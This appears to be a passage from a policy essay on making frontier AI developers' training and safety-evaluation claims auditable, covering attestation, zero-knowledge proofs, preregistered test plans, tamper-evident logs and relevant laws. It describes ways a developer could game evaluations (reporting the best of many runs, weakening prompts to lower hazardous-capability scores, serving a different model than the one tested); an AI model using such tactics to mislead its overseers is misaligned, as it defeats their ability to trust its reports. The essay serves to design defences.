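The auditor has to keep the choice of stretches secret until the developer has committed to the whole run, since a developer that knows no more checks are coming can fake the rest. A log makes this easy because the developer can log every checkpoint and get a witnessed head after the last one. The auditor then uses the next Bitcoin block's hash to pick the stretches. The auditor should also confirm that the stretches join up and lead to the final model. SciCheck as Nguyen and colleagues describe it doesn't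 require this, so a scientist could have one run checked and submit a model from another run.

#### How far this is from a frontier model

The published tests used small models:

| | Parameters in the tests | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Up to 1 billion | 1.3% of the training run |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Up to 117 million | 20–40% more time for the trainer, plus a full repeat by the auditor |
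| *OVIG* | 24.9 million trained, within a model of 4 billion (cost test) | 14.3%, with 5% of the run checked |
| *SciCheck* | Up to 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 810,000 times as many parameters as the largest SciCheck model. The computation SciCheck needs also rules it out at that scale, because most of that computation goes into training the reference model. The spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds per submitted run.

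Spot-checks alone look affordable for a large model. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B cost around $100 million and that one copy of its weights takes up 810 gigabytes. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, they would take up 810 terabytes, and repeating 30 of the stretches between them would cost about $3 million. With 10,000 checkpoints, repeating 30 stretches would cost about $300,000, but storage would rise to 8.1 petabytes. The extra data needed to resume training would add to both storage totals.

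The bigger obstacle is that nobody has shown these tolerances work for a run spread over thousands of chips, or for the reinforcement learning that now shapes much of what frontier models can do. The auditor would also need the developer's data, its weights and a similar cluster of chips. Even then, passing a spot-check would be good evidence that most of the recorded training took place, but only weak evidence that the developer hadn't secretly added something small.

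### Evaluations in protected hardware

Repeating an evaluation takes much less computation than repeating training, so an auditor with access to the model can rerun a test and check whether the recorded score is about right. Without that access, the auditor could rely on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran on which data.

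Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how this would work for a public agency that uses a language model to score grant applications. A safety evaluation could follow much the same steps:

1. The protected environment loads the harness, the test and the model, and the processor hashes them.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old attestation.
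3. The harness runs the test and hashes the transcripts and the score.
4. The hardware signs all these hashes together with the random number.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, and the program's hash against the approved version.

The developer then logs the attestation with the score. If someone changed 62% to 26% before the score reached the log, the record would no longer match the signed hash, and the developer couldn't get a new signature for 26% without making the approved harness produce that score.

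Bicakci says that an attestation doesn't show that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can show that a program produced a certain output from a certain input, and that the input came from a named source, but not that the source was right. A developer that wanted a low hazardous-capability score could give the model a weak prompt, few tools and ten minutes for a task that needs an hour. The attestation would still be valid even though the score was misleading, so someone who understands the test has to read the setup.

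The auditor also has to trust the chip manufacturer and assume that the developer, which keeps the machine in its own building, hasn't broken into it. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. Extracting a key is much harder than editing a database, so attestation still improves protection against management, and greatly improves it against an employee or an AI agent.

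Running a large model inside protected hardware is already practical. Bicakci cites a Microsoft cloud service that does this for ordinary use and earlier research on running safety benchmarks this way. The hardware slows the model somewhat, but this hardly matters for a single evaluation. Scores from human graders are harder to verify, because the hardware can attest to the transcripts but not to the graders.

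### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that the model with hash a41f... gave a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. The auditor wouldn't have to trust any chip manufacturer.

These proofs are slow to produce. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass (running a text through the model once) for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every transcript fitted into one pass, a test with 1,000 questions would take about 250 hours to prove. Frontier models are far larger, and the transcripts of their longer tasks would need many passes. These systems also replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with an exact substitute, so they prove a slightly different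 calculation from the one the model performed. Bicakci regards them as a medium- to long-term option.

Proving training is harder still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a whole run would make it about 500,000 times more expensive. They propose to cut the developer's extra cost to an estimated 2% to 10%, for a 405-billion-parameter model, by leaving most of the run unproven. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, and an auditor would pick a few steps for the developer to prove afterwards. In June 2026, they estimated that a working demonstration would take about 36 months and listed 13 problems to solve first. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of today's leading models.

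Their paper also warns that if all the hashes come from the developer, it could publish a consistent set for a computation that never took place on its real cluster. They therefore propose that the auditor install devices to record traffic between the machines, and require the proofs to match that traffic.

### Runs that nobody logged

Attestations and proofs concern the runs that a developer chooses to present. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time on average, but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer runs the test 20 times without logging anything, then enters only the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

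90 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 93.7

That is about 3.7 points above the model's true score. If the pass mark is 93%, a single run would reach it about 7% of the time, while at least one of 20 runs would reach it about 75% of the time. The logged record could still contain only true statements and have a valid attestation.

The best score rises more slowly as runs are added. The best of five runs is about 2.3 points above the average, and the best of 100 is about 5 points above it. Choosing among different settings can raise a score much more than luck can, as the 15-point gap between two harnesses' scores for LLaMA 65B suggests. Running a test 20 times is good practice if the developer logs all the results, because their average would usually be within half a point of the true score.

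SciCheck doesn't address this problem. It leaves the scientist's early experiments off the record by design, and it checks only the runs the scientist submits.

#### Plans logged beforehand

Medical researchers register trials in advance, which makes selective reporting easier to detect. An AI developer could similarly log a plan that names the model checkpoint, test version, settings, number of runs and rule for combining the results, and get a witnessed head before starting. If the plan specifies the average of 20 runs and the log contains only one, an auditor knows to ask for the other 19. The auditor can also see when a plan has no logged result. The plan needs to include the combining rule because reporting the highest score is cautious on a dangerous-capability test but makes the model look safer on a refusal test.

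A developer can get around this by doing the 20 runs first. It then logs a plan for a single run, waits an hour and logs the best result it already has. The records would still appear to be in the right order.

To prevent this, the developer could use the same Bitcoin method that dates a transcript. The hash of the first block after the plan's witnessed head would be the random seed for both the choice of questions and the model's answers. None of the 20 earlier runs would have used that seed, so the developer would have to run the test again, and the expected score would return to 90%. Any real improvement from trying different settings would remain. That is reasonable for a refusal test if the released model uses the same settings, but on a hazardous-capability test the developer could still pick the settings that made the model look weakest.

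#### Numbered runs

After seeing the seed, the developer could still repeat the test and get different answers because of small rounding differences or a setting that the plan did not fix. To reveal repeated runs, the harness could number all runs consecutively and log a start record before the first question of each. The developer would then have to explain an entry for run 20 if the log had no records of runs 1 to 19.

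A developer that controls the counter can reset it or use a second copy of the harness. The counter is more convincing if it runs inside protected hardware that includes the number in each attestation, provided that nobody can restore the counter to an earlier value. Numbering and the random seed prevent different kinds of cheating. With numbering alone, the developer could try 20 seeds on an ordinary machine, then use the one that gave the most favorable result for its only attested run.

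An honest developer's log will have gaps too, because test runs crash. The plan should define what counts as a void run, and the developer should log the partial transcripts. Otherwise, the developer could blame every bad score on a crash. There seems to be no published trial of either remedy for AI evaluations, so it is hard to say how often real tests would break the rules for innocent reasons.

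Neither remedy helps with a test that the developer never planned to disclose. An engineer might run a test, get an alarming result and tell a manager, who decides not to log it. Because the test had no plan or number, omitting it leaves no visible gap in the log.

#### Counting the computing power

An outsider who knew how much computing a developer had done could subtract the logged runs to find how much was unlogged. This would work for detecting a large unlogged training run, which is hard to hide in the total, but it is almost useless for detecting unlogged evaluations.

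Running a test with 1,000 questions and 10,000 tokens of text per question on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^18 operations, by the common rule of thumb that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the model's training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so twenty secret runs of the test would add 0.0004% to the total. Even if the outside count were accurate to 1%, which would be impressive, the developer could hide about 47,000 runs. A short secret training run on the test questions would also fit easily within that error.

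In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya also expects totals to reveal too little and proposes capturing every job. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between the developer's machines. The outside verifier would receive only hashes of the traffic, and the developer would keep the contents. Later, the verifier would pick random samples, and a sealed-off computer would rerun them to check that they were what the developer had said. A secret evaluation would leave traffic that matched nothing in the log.

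Cankaya designed this for a treaty between hostile states. It requires guards, cabling inspections and constant monitoring of who enters the building, and Cankaya thinks it would have to add less than 10% to hardware costs to be acceptable. It also needs a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch comes from cheating or a fault, because otherwise a developer could cheat with little risk by blaming a malfunction. A regulator is unlikely to demand all this just to check a system card. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's usage records provide a much cheaper outside count, and they at least show which machines were busy when the log shows no activity.

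### Whether the tested model is the released one

Even true and complete records may describe a different model from the one the public uses. The log can connect a training run to a test because both records contain the hash of the same weights, but people who use the model through a website or an app can't check that hash against the weights they are being served. A developer could test a cautious version and release a more compliant one. It could also adjust the model after testing and keep the same name, without intending to deceive anyone.

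Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, compares this with ordinary software. The maker of an operating system can publish a hash for each component, and two copies with the same list of hashes have the same content. AI models have no such list, so a "Model 4.5" today and a "Model 4.5" tomorrow may differ. Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposed three steps in August 2026:

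1. The developer publishes a hash of every version it releases, as part of the model's name, and runs the model in a way that gives repeatable answers.
2. It carries out the tests for the system card in protected hardware and keeps an unalterable record of the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
3. It places a copy of the released model in escrow, with a schedule fixed in advance for making it public, such as when public models have already overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks.

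Once the model is public, anyone can hash it, rerun the tests and compare the transcripts. Tang suggests that before then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model with the published hash gave particular answers.

An MMR would suit the second step, and the hashes from the first step could go into the same log. The plan is attractive mainly because its final check doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation or on a chip manufacturer. A developer that expects the public to have its model in three years also has a good reason not to lie about it now.

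The three-year wait before the release is also a weakness, because people could be using the wrong model without knowing it. The developer could publish the hash a41f... while its servers ran a different model. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to check a frontier model's answers routinely. Attested hardware could show which weights a server had loaded, but the developer would have to use it on every server that deals with the public, not just for one test.

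It is hard to make a model repeat an answer exactly. Companies save money by processing many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the rounding in the model's calculations enough to change a word. The rest of the answer may then go in a different direction. A developer can avoid this by using slower software that keeps the rounding consistent. Without it, a mismatch between two transcripts proves little.

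The weights are also only part of what people use. The instructions the company adds to each conversation, the filters that block some answers and the tools the model can use all affect its behavior, and companies change them often. The published hash would have to cover these too, perhaps as the root of a small Merkle tree with one leaf per component.

Escrow raises questions about who holds the model and who decides when to release it. To check that the file matches the published hash, the custodian has to handle a very valuable file in readable form at some point, which makes the custodian a target for thieves. Whoever decides on release has to judge whether public models really are ahead on every tracked risk, and if they release the weights too early, nobody can take them back. Developers would probably resist escrow, since even an outdated model can reveal how they built its successor.

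An auditor could get some of the benefit without a public release. An auditor who can run the logged checkpoint could send it a few hundred unpublished prompts, send the same prompts to the public service from ordinary customer accounts, and compare the answers. Because of the rounding problem, the auditor would have to measure how often the answers agree, not expect a perfect match. This comparison would probably expose a different model, but not a small change that affects only rare requests.

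## How an outside auditor would use the log, and what the law provides

Suppose a system card lists a new model's score on the hazardous-capability test as 58%, and the company's safety framework calls for extra safeguards at 60% or above. The company keeps the eight-record log from the earlier examples, in which the third record lists the score as 62% and the eighth corrects it to 58%. An auditor visited after the seventh record was added and saved the head. A real log would be far longer, but the steps would be the same.

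### One audit from start to finish

The auditor first gets the latest head from the witnesses rather than from the developer. Four of the five witnesses have signed a head for eight records. Unless at least three witnesses cheated, everyone who relies on them has the same version of the log. If the developer offers a different head for eight records, the auditor has evidence of a split view.

The auditor then asks for a consistency proof from the saved seven-record head to the new one. If the proof verifies, the first seven records have not changed since the last visit.

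The auditor should wait until this point to choose claims from the card, so that the developer has committed to its records without knowing which ones will be checked. The best choices are claims that the release decision depended on, plus a few picked at random. The 58% figure is an obvious candidate because it is just below the threshold. Some claims, such as a general assurance that the model is safe, don't correspond to any record, and the auditor should list them as unchecked.

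For the 58% claim, the auditor requests the correction, the original score, the test plan and the transcripts, each with its salt and an inclusion proof. The auditor checks all four against the witnessed head. If they pass, the auditor knows that everything except the correction dates from before the last visit. The auditor also has the exact text that the developer logged, although that text could still be false.

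Comparing the records with the card takes the longest. The card's 58% matches the corrected score, but the correction moved the score from above the threshold to below it. The auditor therefore regrades the transcripts to check the stated explanation, that the grading software had counted some answers twice. The correction was probably honest if the result is close to 58%. If it is 62%, the card is wrong even though the log is intact.

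The auditor also has to check which model was given the score. The third record contains the hash of the tested weights, and the fifth describes further training, so the company may have released a later model than the one that scored 58%. The sixth and seventh records are a second test plan and a second score. If they cover the same test on the later model, and the second score was 64%, the card is misleading even though its number is genuine.

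Nobody could overlook the seventh record in a log this short, but a random sample of 1,000 records from a log of a million would have only about a 2% chance of including any of 20 unfavorable scores. The developer's index might omit them too, so the auditor needs to search the whole log, which is practical on a computer inside the developer's building. The auditor's program would hash every record, rebuild the peaks and compare them with the witnessed head. If they match, the program has read every record that the developer hasn't erased, and it can count the erased ones. The hashing takes only minutes, and the program can then list every record that mentions the test or the model. The developer could have logged a bad result under a misleading name, so the auditor should also read some of the other records.

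### When a proof fails or the developer refuses

A developer with an intact log can produce any proof in moments, so the auditor can set a short deadline, perhaps two working days, for fixing software faults. If the consistency proof still fails, the auditor should report that the developer couldn't prove that the new log extends the old one, and attach both signed heads. If the developer has kept the first seven records, the auditor can still check them against the saved head. The auditor should trust newer records no more than ordinary company documents.

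If only one record fails, the developer may have supplied a reformatted copy, and the auditor should ask for the original bytes. If those fail too, the auditor can't use that record as evidence but can still use the others.

A developer can have a good reason to refuse a request. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. The auditor can then ask for less, such as a few fields of the record, or send a colleague with the right clearance to read it on site. If the developer still refuses, the auditor should report the claim as unsupported rather than false.

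If a company refuses an auditor's request without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw adverse inferences. They say financial auditing standards already provide for this. They also want an independent body to settle disputes. A log strengthens the auditor's position because a developer that has signed a head for eight records can't deny that it logged a third one.

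### The access an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace this kind of access. Many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and other industries have had poor results from letting companies check their own work. Their proposal, from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What auditors see of the records | Rough cost |
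|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's written statements, plus access to the model | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, records of decisions | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure | Several million dollars a year |

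They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audit described above is roughly AAL-2, except for the search of the whole log.

The proposal leaves tamper-evident logging until AAL-4 because that level would apply it to everything, using software mathematically proved correct. The proposal's guess was that this might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. A log of evaluation records is a much smaller project, so there is little reason to wait for AAL-4 before starting one. AAL-2 auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, but with witnessed heads they would at least know that nobody had rewritten the older records to prepare for their visit.

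Checking a log requires less access to the model than most safety research. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators should be able to examine a model's internal workings, because testing only its outputs can miss dangerous abilities. An auditor of the log needs the records and salts, interviews with the people who approved them, and to watch someone hash the released weights. The auditor can then check what the company wrote about its tests, but not whether the tests were good.

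#### Privacy for the auditor

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from watching or influencing an auditor's tests, since a company that knows the questions can train its next model to answer them. Tlaie and Farrell also call for safeguards that protect both the evaluator and the developer's model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in a trial of PySyft, one tool for this, but only on small systems that were not in production.

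Requests for records can also reveal what the auditor is looking for. If an auditor asks only for biology tests every year, the developer learns that it can be careless about the rest. The auditor can avoid this by searching the whole log on site, if the developer can't see the search terms.

To prevent leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices that the developer issues. But a device that the developer controls could report that a failed proof passed. As a compromise, the auditor could bring a computer, run the checks on it, and leave its storage for the developer to destroy. Heads, leaves and proofs reveal almost nothing, so the auditor can take those home and check them again.

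### What the AI laws require

In December 2026, an auditor can't rely on the law to make a developer keep such a log.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Records to keep | Safety and risk records for ten years, under the voluntary code | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | Same as California |
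| Who may see them | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | No general right to see test records | No general right to see test records |
| Largest penalty for false information | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Tamper-evidence | Apparently not required | Not required | Not required |

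The European Union gives its regulator the most access. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and that a provider can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading information. The Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with companies, so formal demands for test records may be rare.

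The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to follow as a way of meeting their obligations under the Act, sets the record-keeping periods. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists these as at least ten years for detailed records of safety and risk management and at least five for reports of serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also calls for evaluations to be reproducible. A company can show this by securely giving the AI Office enough of its test data, code and documentation. The Code of Practice doesn't seem to require protection against a manager who edits a test result. Its definition of insider threats includes senior management and AI models, but it concerns hostile operations and leaks of models.

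California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and can do so in a system card. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against the larger developers.

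If a developer redacts a paragraph of its card, SB 53 requires it to keep the full paragraph for five years. This rule doesn't cover evidence that the card never mentions. For example, a developer could publish a score of 58% without mentioning the transcripts behind it, then delete them without breaking the rule, though other laws might forbid that.

SB 53 may be more useful for finding tests that nobody logged, since hashes can't reveal them. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who saw a manager suppress an alarming result might qualify for this protection.

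The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, including its five-year rule. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the act originally covered only models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million, but the final version covers the same models as California's law.

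New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no such broad power. The New York office might be able to require developers to keep test records in a tamper-evident form, though a court might find that such a rule goes beyond implementing the act. The firm warned in April that both state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

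### How the rule for stockbrokers works

US securities firms have long had to protect their records from alteration. Rule 17a-4 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, once required them to keep electronic records only on storage that nobody can overwrite. Since January 2023, firms have been able to keep an audit trail instead. The current rule (eCFR) requires the trail to include every change and deletion, the time of each, the identity of whoever made it where applicable, and enough information to recreate the original record.

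Neither option requires hashes or witnesses. A firm's management could probably forge an audit trail that it stores on its own servers, so the rule also relies on other safeguards:

- The firm must be ready at all times to give regulators any record immediately.
- A senior executive or an outside third party with access to the system must sign a promise to provide the records if the firm fails to.
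- The firm must have a backup system or something equivalent.
- Related rules specify which records the firm has to make in the first place.

FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) explains that the signed promise formerly had to come from an outside third party. Accepting an executive's signature instead is cheaper for firms but gives less protection against dishonest managers, since the executive works for them.

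Brokers also differ from AI developers because most trades leave a matching record at another firm, which an examiner can compare with the broker's own. An internal safety test may leave no record outside the developer, so AI developers need witnessed heads more than brokers do.

A Merkle Mountain Range can't force a developer to hand over a record or keep it for ten years, but the broker rule addresses both problems. A good rule for AI developers would combine the two by listing the evaluation records they must make, requiring witnessed heads, and having an outside party with its own access to the records sign the promise to produce them. A developer that lost or withheld a record would then be breaking the law as well as failing an audit.

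### Who should run and witness the log

The developer is the best choice to run the log. Its harness produces the records, so the developer can log them immediately without sending confidential data anywhere. Its conflict of interest is tolerable if independent witnesses sign the log's heads.

An auditor would be a poor choice to operate the log, because it would have to vouch for a log it maintained itself, and the developer might take the log away when it changed auditors. Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on the companies that pay them, and mention that other fields consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees.

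A government institute would last longer than most contracts and could have legal powers. But if it held the records, developers would fear leaks and prosecution, and foreign auditors might not trust it. These worries mostly disappear if the institute is only a witness and never sees the records.

A consortium could run one log for several developers, but they would have to agree on rules and on who pays. The consortium makes more sense as a source of witnesses, because rival developers have little reason to help one another cheat. They could, however, learn from the log heads how quickly a competitor was testing.

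The EU code's definition of "independent external" would be a reasonable test for choosing witnesses. It excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through management. Five suitable witnesses might be two government institutes from different countries, a university, a nonprofit and an audit firm that does no other work for the developer. The current auditor can keep its own copies of the heads without being one of the five.

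### What developers would object to

Cost is the weakest objection to the log itself, because most of the expense is in storing records that a careful company would keep anyway. The audit costs far more, but a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches California's $500 million threshold. Staff time and release delays could matter more to a developer than the auditor's fee.

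Leakage is a more serious concern, because auditors may see security documents, training data or dangerous transcripts, and an auditor with several AI clients could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from company mergers, such as "clean teams" that see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. They also suggest dividing the material among auditors. A log makes this easier because auditors can check their separate records against the same head without sharing the contents.

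Developers would probably object most strongly to the legal exposure. If a model causes harm, a witnessed log could show a court that the company had an alarming score three months before release. Ordinary files might show the same thing, but the company would find it harder to dispute the date or wording of a logged record. The log could also help an honest developer that published 58% because of a grading correction later found to be mistaken. It could support a good-faith defense under SB 53 by showing what the company believed at the time.

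Lawyers might advise staff to test less or write less down. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring certain tests and records, so that a missing record is itself a violation. They could also set lower penalties for a developer that logs a bad result promptly and acts on it. Without such protection, a company could reasonably decide that keeping a voluntary log carries more legal risk than keeping none.
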